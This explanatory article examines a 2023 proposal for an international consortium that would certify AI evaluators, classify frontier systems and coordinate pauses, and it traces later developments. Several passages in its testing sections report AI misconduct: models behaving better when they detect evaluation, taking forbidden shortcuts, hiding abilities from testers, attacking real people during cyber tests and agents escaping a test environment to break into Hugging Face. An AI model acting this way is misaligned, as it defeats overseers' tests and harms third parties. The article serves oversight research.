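# The proposal for an international consortium to evaluate societal-scale AI risks

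## What the 2023 paper proposed and which problems it addressed

The international consortium for AI risk evaluations is a proposed organisation that would coordinate safety tests of the most capable AI systems. Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed it in October 2023 in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Its members would include the companies that build these systems and independent organisations that test them. It would set testing standards, advise governments and help the companies respond together when a test revealed a danger.

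The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 22 October 2023, with revisions on 25 October and 6 November. A shorter version, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023), went to a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its abstract was milder than the first arXiv abstract, referring only to urgency where the earlier one had called the status quo "untenable and, frankly, dangerous".

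Gruetzemacher teaches business analytics at Wichita State University and, according to the profile *Ross Gruetzemacher* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, also directs the Transformative Futures Institute, which supported the work. The other authors included people from Apollo Research and SaferAI, two organisations that assess AI developers from outside. A body that certified evaluators and assigned them work would directly affect both organisations, so the authors had some stake in what they recommended, though much of their criticism is of evaluators.

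### The terms

The 2023 paper uses "evaluation" to mean an empirical assessment of a model's performance, abilities or risks. Engineers more often speak of testing, which means checking a product against a specification or an intended purpose, and developers of general-purpose AI often ignore both. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that assesses the developer's systems. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. It may show abilities that nobody has seen before, so evaluators cannot rely on earlier tests alone.

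A societal-scale risk is a risk from AI to large social systems, nations or other large groups, when the harm would be widespread enough. The 2023 paper contrasts it with "extreme" risk, a narrower term that other researchers had tied to harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. AI that slowly concentrated economic and political power in a few hands might never cause deaths or financial losses on that scale, yet it would count as a societal-scale risk. The wider term covers more of what people worry about but is less precise, because "widespread enough" doesn't give evaluators a numerical threshold to test against.

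### Few evaluators, with close ties to developers

The 2023 paper listed six third-party evaluators as of September 2023. Of the established ones, the authors judged that only the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had a strong record of objective and robust research, while the rest had strong ties to the companies whose systems they tested. This judgement concerned reputation and connections, and the authors did not compare the quality of the evaluators' tests. There was little record to compare. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) dates the take-off of AI evaluation, in industry and a few nonprofits, to late 2022 and early 2023.

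Commercial and public efforts did little to fill the gap. Scale AI seemed to be the only major firm selling a testing platform for large general-purpose models, and according to the 2023 paper, it paid minimal attention to risk. Public frameworks mostly covered near-term dangers of limited scope, with the possible exception of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. But there was demand for evaluation. The paper cites a survey of experts on fifty safety measures, in which risk assessment before deployment and tests for dangerous abilities ranked highest.

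An evaluator with close ties to a developer may play down risks that implicate the developer, most obviously concentration of power. It may also favour tests that the developer's systems are likely to pass, deliberately or not, until the results mean little. The paper acknowledges that some closeness is hard to avoid, because few people can do this work and they tend to know one another. But developers' access rules made the problem worse by favouring evaluators with personal connections. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers had an opaque admissions process, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme. Google DeepMind researchers had also suggested that developers were best placed to evaluate their systems' abilities themselves, with minimal outside involvement.

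The 2023 paper also called for evaluators from more countries, since attitudes to risk vary by region and a small group of technical experts was unlikely to win public trust.

This part of the diagnosis still held in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counted only a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. Evaluators still depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI evaluation researcher, is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

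### Races to the bottom

Adding evaluators creates another problem, because a developer with more evaluators to choose from can shop around for the most lenient. Suppose a government requires every advanced AI system to pass an accredited evaluator's assessment before release, but lets the developer pick the evaluator. A pass from any evaluator brings the same permission to release, so the developer has a reason to pick the least demanding one. Strict evaluators must then relax their standards or lose customers to lenient ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that some of the worst evaluators eventually capture the market.

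The same incentives affect evaluators. An outside evaluator who reports a serious problem loses business, and an in-house evaluator who reports one delays their employer's product. Evaluators therefore look less hard for problems and interpret ambiguous results generously. Cultural pressure to take safety seriously may not change much, since evaluators can satisfy it by publicising minor risks that do not threaten the release schedule.

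Two loops then compound the damage. One runs through investment: when evaluators report few risks, scrutiny looks unnecessary, spending on methods falls, and the weaker methods find even less. The other runs through workplace norms. The longer development goes on without reported trouble, the higher the social price for whoever reports some, and the fewer people are willing to pay it. (The authors call all this negative feedback, because it damps anything that would disrupt development. Each loop taken by itself is self-reinforcing.)

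The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence in the paper is thin. The paper cites a *Washington Post* report that Facebook suppressed what it knew about harms in its models, and an *MIT Technology Review* account of a Google researcher reportedly forced to resign over an article on the harms of large language models. Both are cases of pressure inside a company. The claim that evaluators would undercut one another to win clients was a forecast. Financial auditing supports it better. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as failures that show the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

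Countries can also race to loosen their rules, because a country with looser rules attracts AI companies and keeps much of the economic gain, while most of the harm from a societal-scale risk falls on other countries. In an invented example, loosening its rules earns a country $10 billion and adds $40 billion of expected harm worldwide, a tenth of which falls on that country. The country gains $6 billion overall, while the world as a whole loses $30 billion. In 2023 there was also no authoritative standard for evaluating frontier AI, so a government that wanted weak rules could copy the least demanding standard available and cite it as precedent.

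### Duplicated work, missing work and poor communication

Evaluators who do not coordinate may all work on the same risks. The 2023 paper gives the example of half of them studying deception while nobody studies concentration of power or long-horizon planning. Rewards for quick progress would also draw evaluators towards risks that are easy to measure. Some repetition is useful because the science is young and one evaluator's result needs independent checking. The proposal therefore aims for planned overlap, with at least one organisation advancing the science of each important risk. The paper also raises the concern that a single developer's volunteer scheme, such as OpenAI's network for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system behave dangerously), could absorb people whom the whole field needs.

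Some of that skew remains. According to Brundage and colleagues, third-party assessments that draw on non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception-related risks and seldom examine how a company governs itself.

There was also no public forum for evaluations of frontier AI risk, so policymakers had no impartial authority to consult. Evaluators who found a flaw in a method, or a dangerous ability in a model, had to report it through personal contacts or academic papers. The field also lacked shared definitions and reporting standards. The paper suggested both public and private communication channels, since some findings are unsafe to publish.

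There has been some progress here. Evaluators now have an AI Evaluator Forum, and people from the European AI Office, RAND, METR and SaferAI co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), in which they thank participants in workshops of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators. But Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that their threat models and scoring differ so much that comparing results is often difficult or meaningless. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still lists coordinating safety evaluations as a first priority, because different benchmarks and red-team tasks can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

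Nor had anyone settled who would organise a joint response, such as a pause by several developers, after a test found a dangerous ability.

The last problem was limited capacity to evaluate AI systems. The paper cited a prediction that within 18 months some organisations would have the computing power to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More developers would be able to build dangerous systems, and each system would need more intensive evaluation. A year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* observed that reliance on independent evaluators had limited the field's ability to keep pace with industry. According to Brundage and colleagues, by January 2026 evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment and often had only days.

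### The case for a hub

The proposed remedy was to put one organisation in the middle. A little arithmetic shows the attraction. Take an invented field of 6 evaluators, 5 developers and 10 regulators, in which every member of each group must deal with every member of the other two. The number of links is

$$6 \times 5 + 6 \times 10 + 5 \times 10 = 140.$$

If everyone deals with a central hub instead, 21 links (6 + 5 + 10) are enough. A seventh evaluator would then add one link rather than 15.

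The count somewhat understates the links needed with a hub, because an evaluator still has to get access to a developer's system. If the 30 links between evaluators and developers remain, the total with a hub is 51, still far below 140. But fewer links don't necessarily mean faster communication. A message that once went straight from evaluator to regulator now has to go through the hub, where the same office handles every message. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that a consortium could make coordination harder by adding a layer of communication. Their case therefore depends on the hub doing something the separate links cannot, such as getting everyone to accept one standard.

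They gave the consortium three objectives:

- to act as an intermediary between evaluators, developers, governments and others such as academics and civil society groups, and to coordinate responses to what evaluations find;
- to set and implement standards quickly, with as little bureaucracy as possible;
- to advise regulators, both on building their own capacity to assess risk and on checking evaluators' competence through certification.

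The paper does not insist on all three. If support is weak, the founders could begin with a trial involving a few willing evaluators and at least one frontier developer, or with standards alone. The consortium could also complement the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which was already signalling that it would take an active part in evaluations. The paper says that its most important lessons concern the need for coordination, and that a consortium is one way to achieve it.

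### The founding plan and what followed

The paper ends with six steps:

1. Collect feedback from AI researchers, think tanks and potential stakeholders.
2. Continue research on similar existing organisations.
3. Hold a workshop where experts and future stakeholders explore how to structure the consortium.
4. Assemble a new team to work the feedback into a detailed plan.
5. Raise money for that plan.
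6. Form the consortium: choose an advisory board, a board of directors and an executive team, bring in evaluators and begin operations.

The documented follow-up is modest and focuses on American institutions rather than an international consortium. On 2 February 2024, Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024) sent recommendations to NIST in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*. They cited the 2023 paper and reused its idea of matching the intensity of evaluation to a system's size and risk. They still described the testing community as global, but they asked for more money for NIST and its new AI safety institute, and for a US national centre of excellence with a highly secure computing cluster where outside researchers could study developers' models.

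*Envisioning a Healthy and Thriving Ecosystem for Assessment of Foundation Models* (2024), a shorter text by Gruetzemacher, Kumar and Kilian for a symposium at Stanford, made much the same case. It invited criticism and alternative ideas, which is similar to the first step, but it did so for the assessment field in general. It also acknowledged that its suggestions were "U.S.-centric". Neither text reports a stakeholder workshop, a new planning team, funding or the founding of a consortium.

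That month Gruetzemacher joined a different consortium, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. He was one of two representatives for Wichita State University, which became one of its more than 200 members, according to the university's *Wichita State joins national consortium dedicated to AI safety* (2024). NIST, which had set up the consortium, renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in 2026. Its work now includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). In 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues had warned that a consortium built even partly around one nation's priorities would struggle to get researchers elsewhere to cooperate.

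## How a system would be sorted, tested and, if dangerous, stopped

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that a developer apply to the consortium before training a system. The consortium would then class the planned system as frontier or fringe. "Fringe" is the paper's term for an advanced system behind the frontier that still needs rigorous testing.

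Both classes face equally strict tests for known dangers. Frontier systems also go through continuous red teaming and evaluation during training, to find abilities that no existing test covers. Fringe systems skip this step because evaluators have already studied systems of that size. The authors thought it plausible that fringe systems would greatly outnumber frontier ones, because they cost less to train. In that case, the sorting would save scarce red teamers for the few systems that need them. Software might even take over the fringe evaluations, though the authors concede in a footnote that this would require frontier systems that people could verify as trustworthy.

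The main sorting factor would be scale, an aggregate measure that includes the computing operations used in training. The proposal gave no number. It allowed for other factors, whose weight could change with the technology, and left open how to class a model fine-tuned from a frontier model. It called its diagram of the process an oversimplification.

### Safety levels and the moving frontier

The idea of looking one step ahead comes from responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer publishes which abilities it is prepared to handle safely and at what point the risk would be too great to deploy its systems or make them more capable. ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, promoted these policies, and Anthropic published one in 2023.

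Anthropic's policy had a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels rose with the risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic defined at about the same scale as "extreme" risk. In 2023 the leading systems, presumably including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were at ASL-2. Evaluators had to check a system at each level for warning signs of the next, so someone had to define those signs before anyone trained the system. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but had committed to do so before it trained ASL-3 models.

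The consortium would apply this rule to every developer. When systems at a new level appeared, all systems the size of the old frontier systems would become fringe systems. Evaluators would know what to look for in these systems, although the systems would be no safer than before.

The scale borrowed from Anthropic's policy doesn't quite fit the consortium's remit, because it leaves out slower harms such as concentration of power. Anthropic intended the policy to complement its work on other societal-scale risks, so the consortium would have needed a second scale for those, which the proposal did not include.

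Other developers soon adopted similar policies. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reported that 18 companies had agreed to write one, but that the commitments were voluntary and carried no explicit penalty for breaking them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers usually specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. An evaluator might test for that ability by having novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

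By late 2026 Anthropic had begun to limit its own pace as well as set thresholds for individual models. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a rule would make the central promise of a scaling policy a legal requirement.

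### From an alarm to a joint response

A scaling policy covers only the dangers that the company writing it thought to list, and it binds only that company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected some dangerous abilities to appear without warning, and they wanted a coordinated evaluation-based risk response (CERR) for those.

The proposal builds on a scheme from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If an internal or external evaluation found a dangerous ability, frontier developers would jointly pause the training, evaluation or deployment of the system that had it, and of other systems that might have it. Alaga and Schuett described four practical versions, all of which depended on collective action. The case for including other developers' systems is that developers build similar systems by similar methods, so a danger in one is evidence about the rest. A joint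 pause also makes each developer less likely to fall behind, because its rivals pause too.

CERR also covers responses other than a pause, such as restricting who can use a system or what they can use it for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed that the consortium coordinate the response, but they added little about which response should follow which finding.

### How an alarm becomes a standard

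Under the proposal, the founding members would agree on the first testing standards by consensus. Each time evaluators raised an alarm about a new dangerous ability, the consortium would also write or revise a standard to cover it. If regulators were willing to defer to the consortium, the change could take effect without a full bureaucratic review. The consortium would need standards for reporting results as well as for running tests. The authors thought the reporting standards might be more urgent, because Anthropic had described difficulties in working with outside evaluators.

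Their model for speed was FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which connects public and private teams that respond to cyberattacks and sets standards for their work. They contrasted it with the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards effectively but usually with less urgency. They argued that news of a dangerous ability should spread as quickly as security researchers share zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists.

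The comparison is limited. Software companies can usually patch a flaw, after which publishing the details does less harm, but a dangerous ability may have no patch. Competitors also learn from the warning what their own systems could achieve. Sharing more detail would help other evaluators test for the ability, but it would also make the ability easier to reproduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not explain how FIRST adopts standards quickly, so it serves in their paper more as an example of the goal than as a procedure to copy.

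### An invented case

Suppose the frontier is at ASL-2, the consortium sets its threshold for frontier systems at $10^{26}$ training operations, and a developer applies to train a system called Heron with $3 \times 10^{26}$. The consortium classes Heron as a frontier system and confirms that evaluators have agreed on the warning signs of ASL-3. During training, evaluators test successive versions of Heron for those signs while red teamers look for other dangerous abilities. In the fourth month, a red team discovers that Heron can, without human help, find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water plants. Nobody had listed that ability, so no developer's scaling policy has a rule for it.

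The red team alerts the consortium. That day the consortium sends the other evaluators and frontier developers a description of the ability, without the working attacks. Two rivals have systems of about the same size. Heron's developer stops training, and so does the rival that is training Osprey. The other rival has already released its system, Egret, and blocks its use for security work while evaluators check it. Within two weeks the evaluators build a repeatable test for the ability. Egret lacks the ability and returns to normal service. Osprey has it, and both Osprey and Heron stay paused until their developers can show that their safeguards work.

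The new test becomes part of the standard and applies to the next applicant from the first day of training. Some years later, after ASL-3 systems have advanced the frontier, a start-up applies to train a system of Heron's size, which the consortium now classes as fringe. Evaluators run the water-plant test along with all the others, but nobody red-teams the system continuously.

The example has to fill several gaps in the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not specify who would order a pause, how severe a finding would have to be to trigger one, or when developers could resume. They wanted each evaluator to recommend approval or rejection, but gave no rule for what would happen if evaluators disagreed.

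### Sorting by training compute

Sorting by scale works only if systems trained with more computing power are also more capable. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

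Suppose better algorithms had let Heron's developer build the same system with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The consortium would have mistakenly classed it as fringe. Evaluators would still have run every known test, but no red team would have looked for an unlisted ability, so the attack on water plants might have been discovered only after release.

Compute can still help sort systems despite the disclosure, which covers "most" Claude models. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest ones may well have used more. The consortium could also lower its compute threshold, but it would then class more unremarkable systems as frontier and use up red teamers' time on them.

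A limit based on pretraining loss would have a similar problem. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relayed Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with almost identical loss. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

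The proposal allows factors other than scale to count too. But the consortium would sort systems before training, and the measures Kaplan prefers, such as a capability score after all training is complete, need a trained model. The consortium could sensibly fix this by classifying each system provisionally and revising the class as test results came in. The 2023 design allows reclassification only from frontier to fringe.

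### How much a clean test result is worth

Even a correctly sorted system can slip through if the tests miss what it can do. Bova and colleagues, who cite the consortium proposal, built a mathematical model of how soon tests would detect a danger. They put danger on a single scale and take the result of an evaluation, $\hat{y}$, to be the highest level of danger that any test detects. A function $r(u)$ gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level $u$. If a system's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold that matters is $y^*$, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

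$$P(\hat{y} \geq y^*) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. When a system has only just crossed the threshold, that sum is almost zero, and so is the chance of detection. If the sensitivity were a constant 0.5, an invented figure, the chance of detection would be 39% at one unit past the threshold, 63% at two units and 90% at 4.6 units. Doubling the sensitivity would halve the distance needed to reach 90%. Until the tests detect the crossing, the evaluation underestimates the danger, and any response triggered by an alarm comes late.

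Missing tests are worse than weak ones, because if evaluators have no tests for anything more than one unit above the threshold, the chance of detection stays at 39% however dangerous the system becomes. This is a good reason to define warning signs a level ahead, as the ASL rule required. Bova and colleagues similarly recommend balancing investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that competition between developers can prevent testing resources from building up, or keep developers from acting on good results.

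Their model has no false alarms, because a test never comes back positive for a level of danger the system has not reached. A real consortium could not rule them out. A single false alarm could halt work at several companies, and after a few, developers would be slower to respond to the next alarm.

A system that can detect when someone is testing it poses a harder problem. Detecting a possible test makes the results wrong only if it changes how the system behaves.

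When Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it looked for changes in behavior caused by the model believing it was being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal activity suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. But Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

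A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, measured the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the environment measured how agents behave. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author called the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to turn a failed evaluation into a pass.

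Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted several different evaluators to test each frontier system, because they did not expect any single organisation's evaluation to be infallible. This redundancy helps most when the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If three evaluators each have an independent 40% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all three miss it is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. If there is also a 30% chance that the system recognises every test and hides the ability, the chance of a complete miss rises to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.064$, or about 34%, and adding more evaluators could never bring it below 30%. Evaluators would need tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or some way to detect the concealment, to reduce the risk further.

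Concealment may be getting harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The study behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

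Alarms keep more of their value than clean results do. In July 2026, during AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the situation is simulated. Under the 2023 proposal, an alarm was meant to lead to a better standard in roughly this way, but this remained one team's recommendation, with no consortium to make it a common rule.

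### Whether developers have ever paused together

An incident in July 2026 also came close to the case that CERR was designed for. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had shown a dangerous ability during a test, and other companies had reason to wonder about their own systems. Järviniemi and colleagues later found behaviour like that of Mythos 5 in models from several developers, which supports the assumption behind coordinated pausing that similar systems share dangers.

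No joint pause appears to have followed. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* still described coordination on the pace of development as something Amodei had called for but that had not yet happened. Anthropic alone decided on its six-week delay in November, and Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that considers a six-week delay so significant has good reason to want its rivals to pause too.

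By then, the developers were at least discussing shared rules. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected to relying on loss. His alternative, in Faisal's account, combines a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Both plans resemble a scaling policy with shared thresholds. Neither has an obvious trigger for dangers nobody had listed, which CERR was meant to address.

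Any joint pause also needs a way to check that everyone has stopped. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job their chips run and disclose how much computing power they use to make models more capable. They argue that the basic version would not be reliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The 2023 proposal had no comparable check and left it to other bodies to catch developers who trained systems outside the proper channels.

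## How evaluators would be chosen, certified and paid

The 2023 proposal would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A government regulator would rely on the consortium, which would certify independent evaluators and assign them to systems that needed testing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write this chain as R–I1–I2–T, where R is the regulator, I1 and I2 are the two intermediaries (the consortium and the evaluators), and T is the target (the developer). An earlier model of regulation had only one intermediary.

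The chain extends an existing idea, the regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. Legislators struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, and when they leave the requirements to industry, companies end up making value judgements that ought to rest with people who answer to voters. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.)

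In the market Hadfield and Clark propose, the government sets an outcome, such as how often a bank's AI system may approve a fraudulent transaction. Private regulators earn a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome, and the government audits these regulators. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to produce new tools, such as software that regularly samples a bank's transactions.

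The consortium would take over the licensing of evaluators. A government with few AI experts could then rely on the consortium's expertise, but it would be further removed from the tests and would have to judge how well the consortium was assessing evaluators. The consortium could also assign evaluators to systems. For a system like Heron, the invented case above, it might send one evaluator certified to test for cyberattack risks and another certified to test for biological risks, and each would write a report.

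Evaluators would be assigned customers and could not set their own prices, so they could compete only for certification. This removes much of what makes a market competitive, yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues still expected evaluators to offer the best quality at the lowest cost.

### Whether scarce certificates would stop a race to the bottom

The proposal would limit the number of certificates for each type of risk. It might start with only a few types, such as biological risks, cyber risks and ethical concerns, and add others later for unlisted dangers. Panels of experts without conflicts of interest would choose which evaluators receive certificates. A higher level of accreditation would reserve the strongest evaluators for frontier systems, while commercial platforms such as Scale AI's could help evaluate fringe systems.

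The number of certificates would be limited because red teaming is hard to accredit. A panel can check an evaluator's staff and methods, but it can't easily check how hard the evaluator will look for something unexpected. The hope was that competition for a few certificates would motivate evaluators to search thoroughly.

Scarcity would do little if developers could still choose among the certificate holders, because the most lenient holder would still attract the most business. Assignment removes that reward for leniency, but it doesn't reward thoroughness. An evaluator with guaranteed work at a fixed price makes more money by doing less, unless it fears losing its certificate. Let $c$ be the extra cost of a thorough evaluation, $V$ the future profit from keeping the certificate, and $q$ the added chance of losing it after careless work. The evaluator has a financial reason to be thorough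 only if

$$qV > c.$$

Suppose the holders of one type of certificate share $30 million in future profit equally, and thorough work costs an extra $2 million (both figures are invented). With ten holders, each certificate is worth $3 million, so thorough work pays off only if careless work carries at least a 67% chance of losing the certificate. With three holders, each certificate is worth $10 million, and a 20% chance is enough. Issuing fewer certificates therefore encourages thorough work. But if carelessness comes to light only after an accident, the chance of losing the certificate might be 2%. Each of the three holders would then risk an expected $200,000 to save $2 million, and even a single holder with the whole $30 million would risk only $600,000.

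Hadfield and Clark's proposed market has a similar weak point. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of their proposal, private regulators would not compete on quality, because each would have to show that it achieves the required outcome to get and keep its licence. That test is workable for fraud, which happens often enough to count. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient evaluator can have the same clean record as a strict one for years.

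The consortium could catch careless work more often by planting a dangerous ability in a practice model and seeing which evaluators find it. It could also compare the reports of evaluators who tested the same system, since the proposal already calls for several evaluators for each frontier system. But it would have to be willing to withdraw certificates, which is difficult if only two organisations in the world can do a particular kind of test. Under the proposal, the consortium could bring in academics if demand exceeded the supply of certified evaluators.

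### Fixed prices and a small profession

If evaluators must accept the work that the consortium assigns, somebody has to set the price. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that fixed prices would also let the consortium pay more for neglected work, for example if too many evaluators specialised in cyberattacks and too few in concentration of power.

In the United States, however, competitors who agree on prices usually break antitrust law, which covers non-profit organisations too. The authors suggested that regulators or developers could mandate the prices, or that the law might make an exception. Letting developers set the prices looks like the worst of these options, since they are the customers and would decide together how much to spend on scrutiny of themselves. Prices set by a regulator would be easier to defend legally, but an international consortium would need a willing regulator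 in each country where it worked.

The consortium might also hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that an evaluator could reject a system without risking future work. The authors doubted that this was realistic. Evaluators would have to keep their areas of expertise secret, and in such a small field, a developer could often guess from the tests in a report who had written it. The panels that certify evaluators would have to come from the same small field, and most of the people qualified to judge an evaluator have probably worked with it or competed against it.

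### Members, votes and capture

The paper offers the Geosynthetic Institute as a precedent. This is a consortium for the fabrics engineers use to drain or stabilise soil, and its members include manufacturers, testing laboratories, consulting firms, universities and public bodies such as the US Federal Highway Administration. The institute accredits laboratories, certifies products and writes specifications. It has separate branches for education, research, information, certification and accreditation, and uses its research into the field's shortcomings to inform its evaluations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the AI consortium copy this structure and study problems in evaluation methods that for-profit labs neglect.

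The institute is evidence that a product's makers and testers can belong to one organisation. But laboratories can measure a fabric's strength repeatedly and compare results, whereas evaluators of frontier AI have few settled tests. This would make it easier for members with a stake in the result to skew the standards in their own favour.

To guard against conflicts of interest, the proposal would let members with a real or perceived conflict take part only passively, while the others made decisions and wrote standards. This would clearly keep developers from voting. It is less clear how it would apply to evaluators, who would otherwise vote on the standards, prices and number of certificates that determine their own income. Because the first standards require consensus, any developer with a say at that stage could in effect veto them.

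Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that the consortium could turn into a lobby if developers or evaluators gained too much power in it. They wanted a governing body of policymakers, academics, and experts in AI, risk and the abilities under test, but they expected developers to offer such people higher salaries. They also saw less obvious risks that developers might join only to shape the tests in their own favour or to learn from others without contributing, and that an organisation can last for years without making progress if its best staff leave.

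### Who would pay

The proposal leaves the funding open and discusses several options. Under one, developers would pay evaluators, who would pass some of the money to the consortium as dues. This would make the companies that create the risk pay for testing it. But if the dues were a flat fee per evaluator, the consortium would earn more by certifying more evaluators, which conflicts with keeping certificates scarce.

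Governments could subsidise the consortium instead, but they could then threaten to cut its budget if they disliked its decisions. Mixing public and private money would make it less dependent on either, although both kinds of funder could still put pressure on it.

The most developed funding option is modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states contribute in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP), but each has one vote. If three countries with GDPs of $20 trillion, $4 trillion and $1 trillion shared a $50 million budget under these rules, they would pay $40 million, $8 million and $2 million. The largest would pay 80% of the budget but have only a third of the votes. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, CERN's larger contributors have occasionally sought influence in proportion to their payments and have largely failed.

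Equal votes don't stop a large contributor from leaving, though, and research consortia can collapse when they depend too heavily on one member, according to the proposal. A country that was home to several frontier developers would have more reason than a CERN member to use its contribution as leverage, because CERN doesn't regulate its members' industries.

### The case for leaving capability tests to developers

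According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers wanted developers to test their own systems' capabilities, companies that build applications to be mainly responsible for risks in how people use a system, and outside parties to evaluate its wider effects on society. They wanted developers to test capabilities partly because unreleased systems contain new, proprietary components that outsiders would not know well enough to give reliable assurances about.

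Gruetzemacher and colleagues replied that this argument "rings hollow" because states already let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine nuclear technology that is just as sensitive and unfamiliar, sometimes in fortified facilities cut off from outside networks. They also suspected that developers wanted to avoid liability for misuse.

The nuclear comparison answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about expertise. Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether a state has diverted material whose properties they understand. An AI evaluator has to find out what a system can do, and the engineers who built it may know better how to draw out its abilities. This is a good argument for making those engineers help the evaluator, but a weak one for letting their employer judge the result. Evaluators need secrecy too, because a developer that sees their tests could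 train its system to pass them. *Position* (2025) argues that effective outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs mutual privacy.

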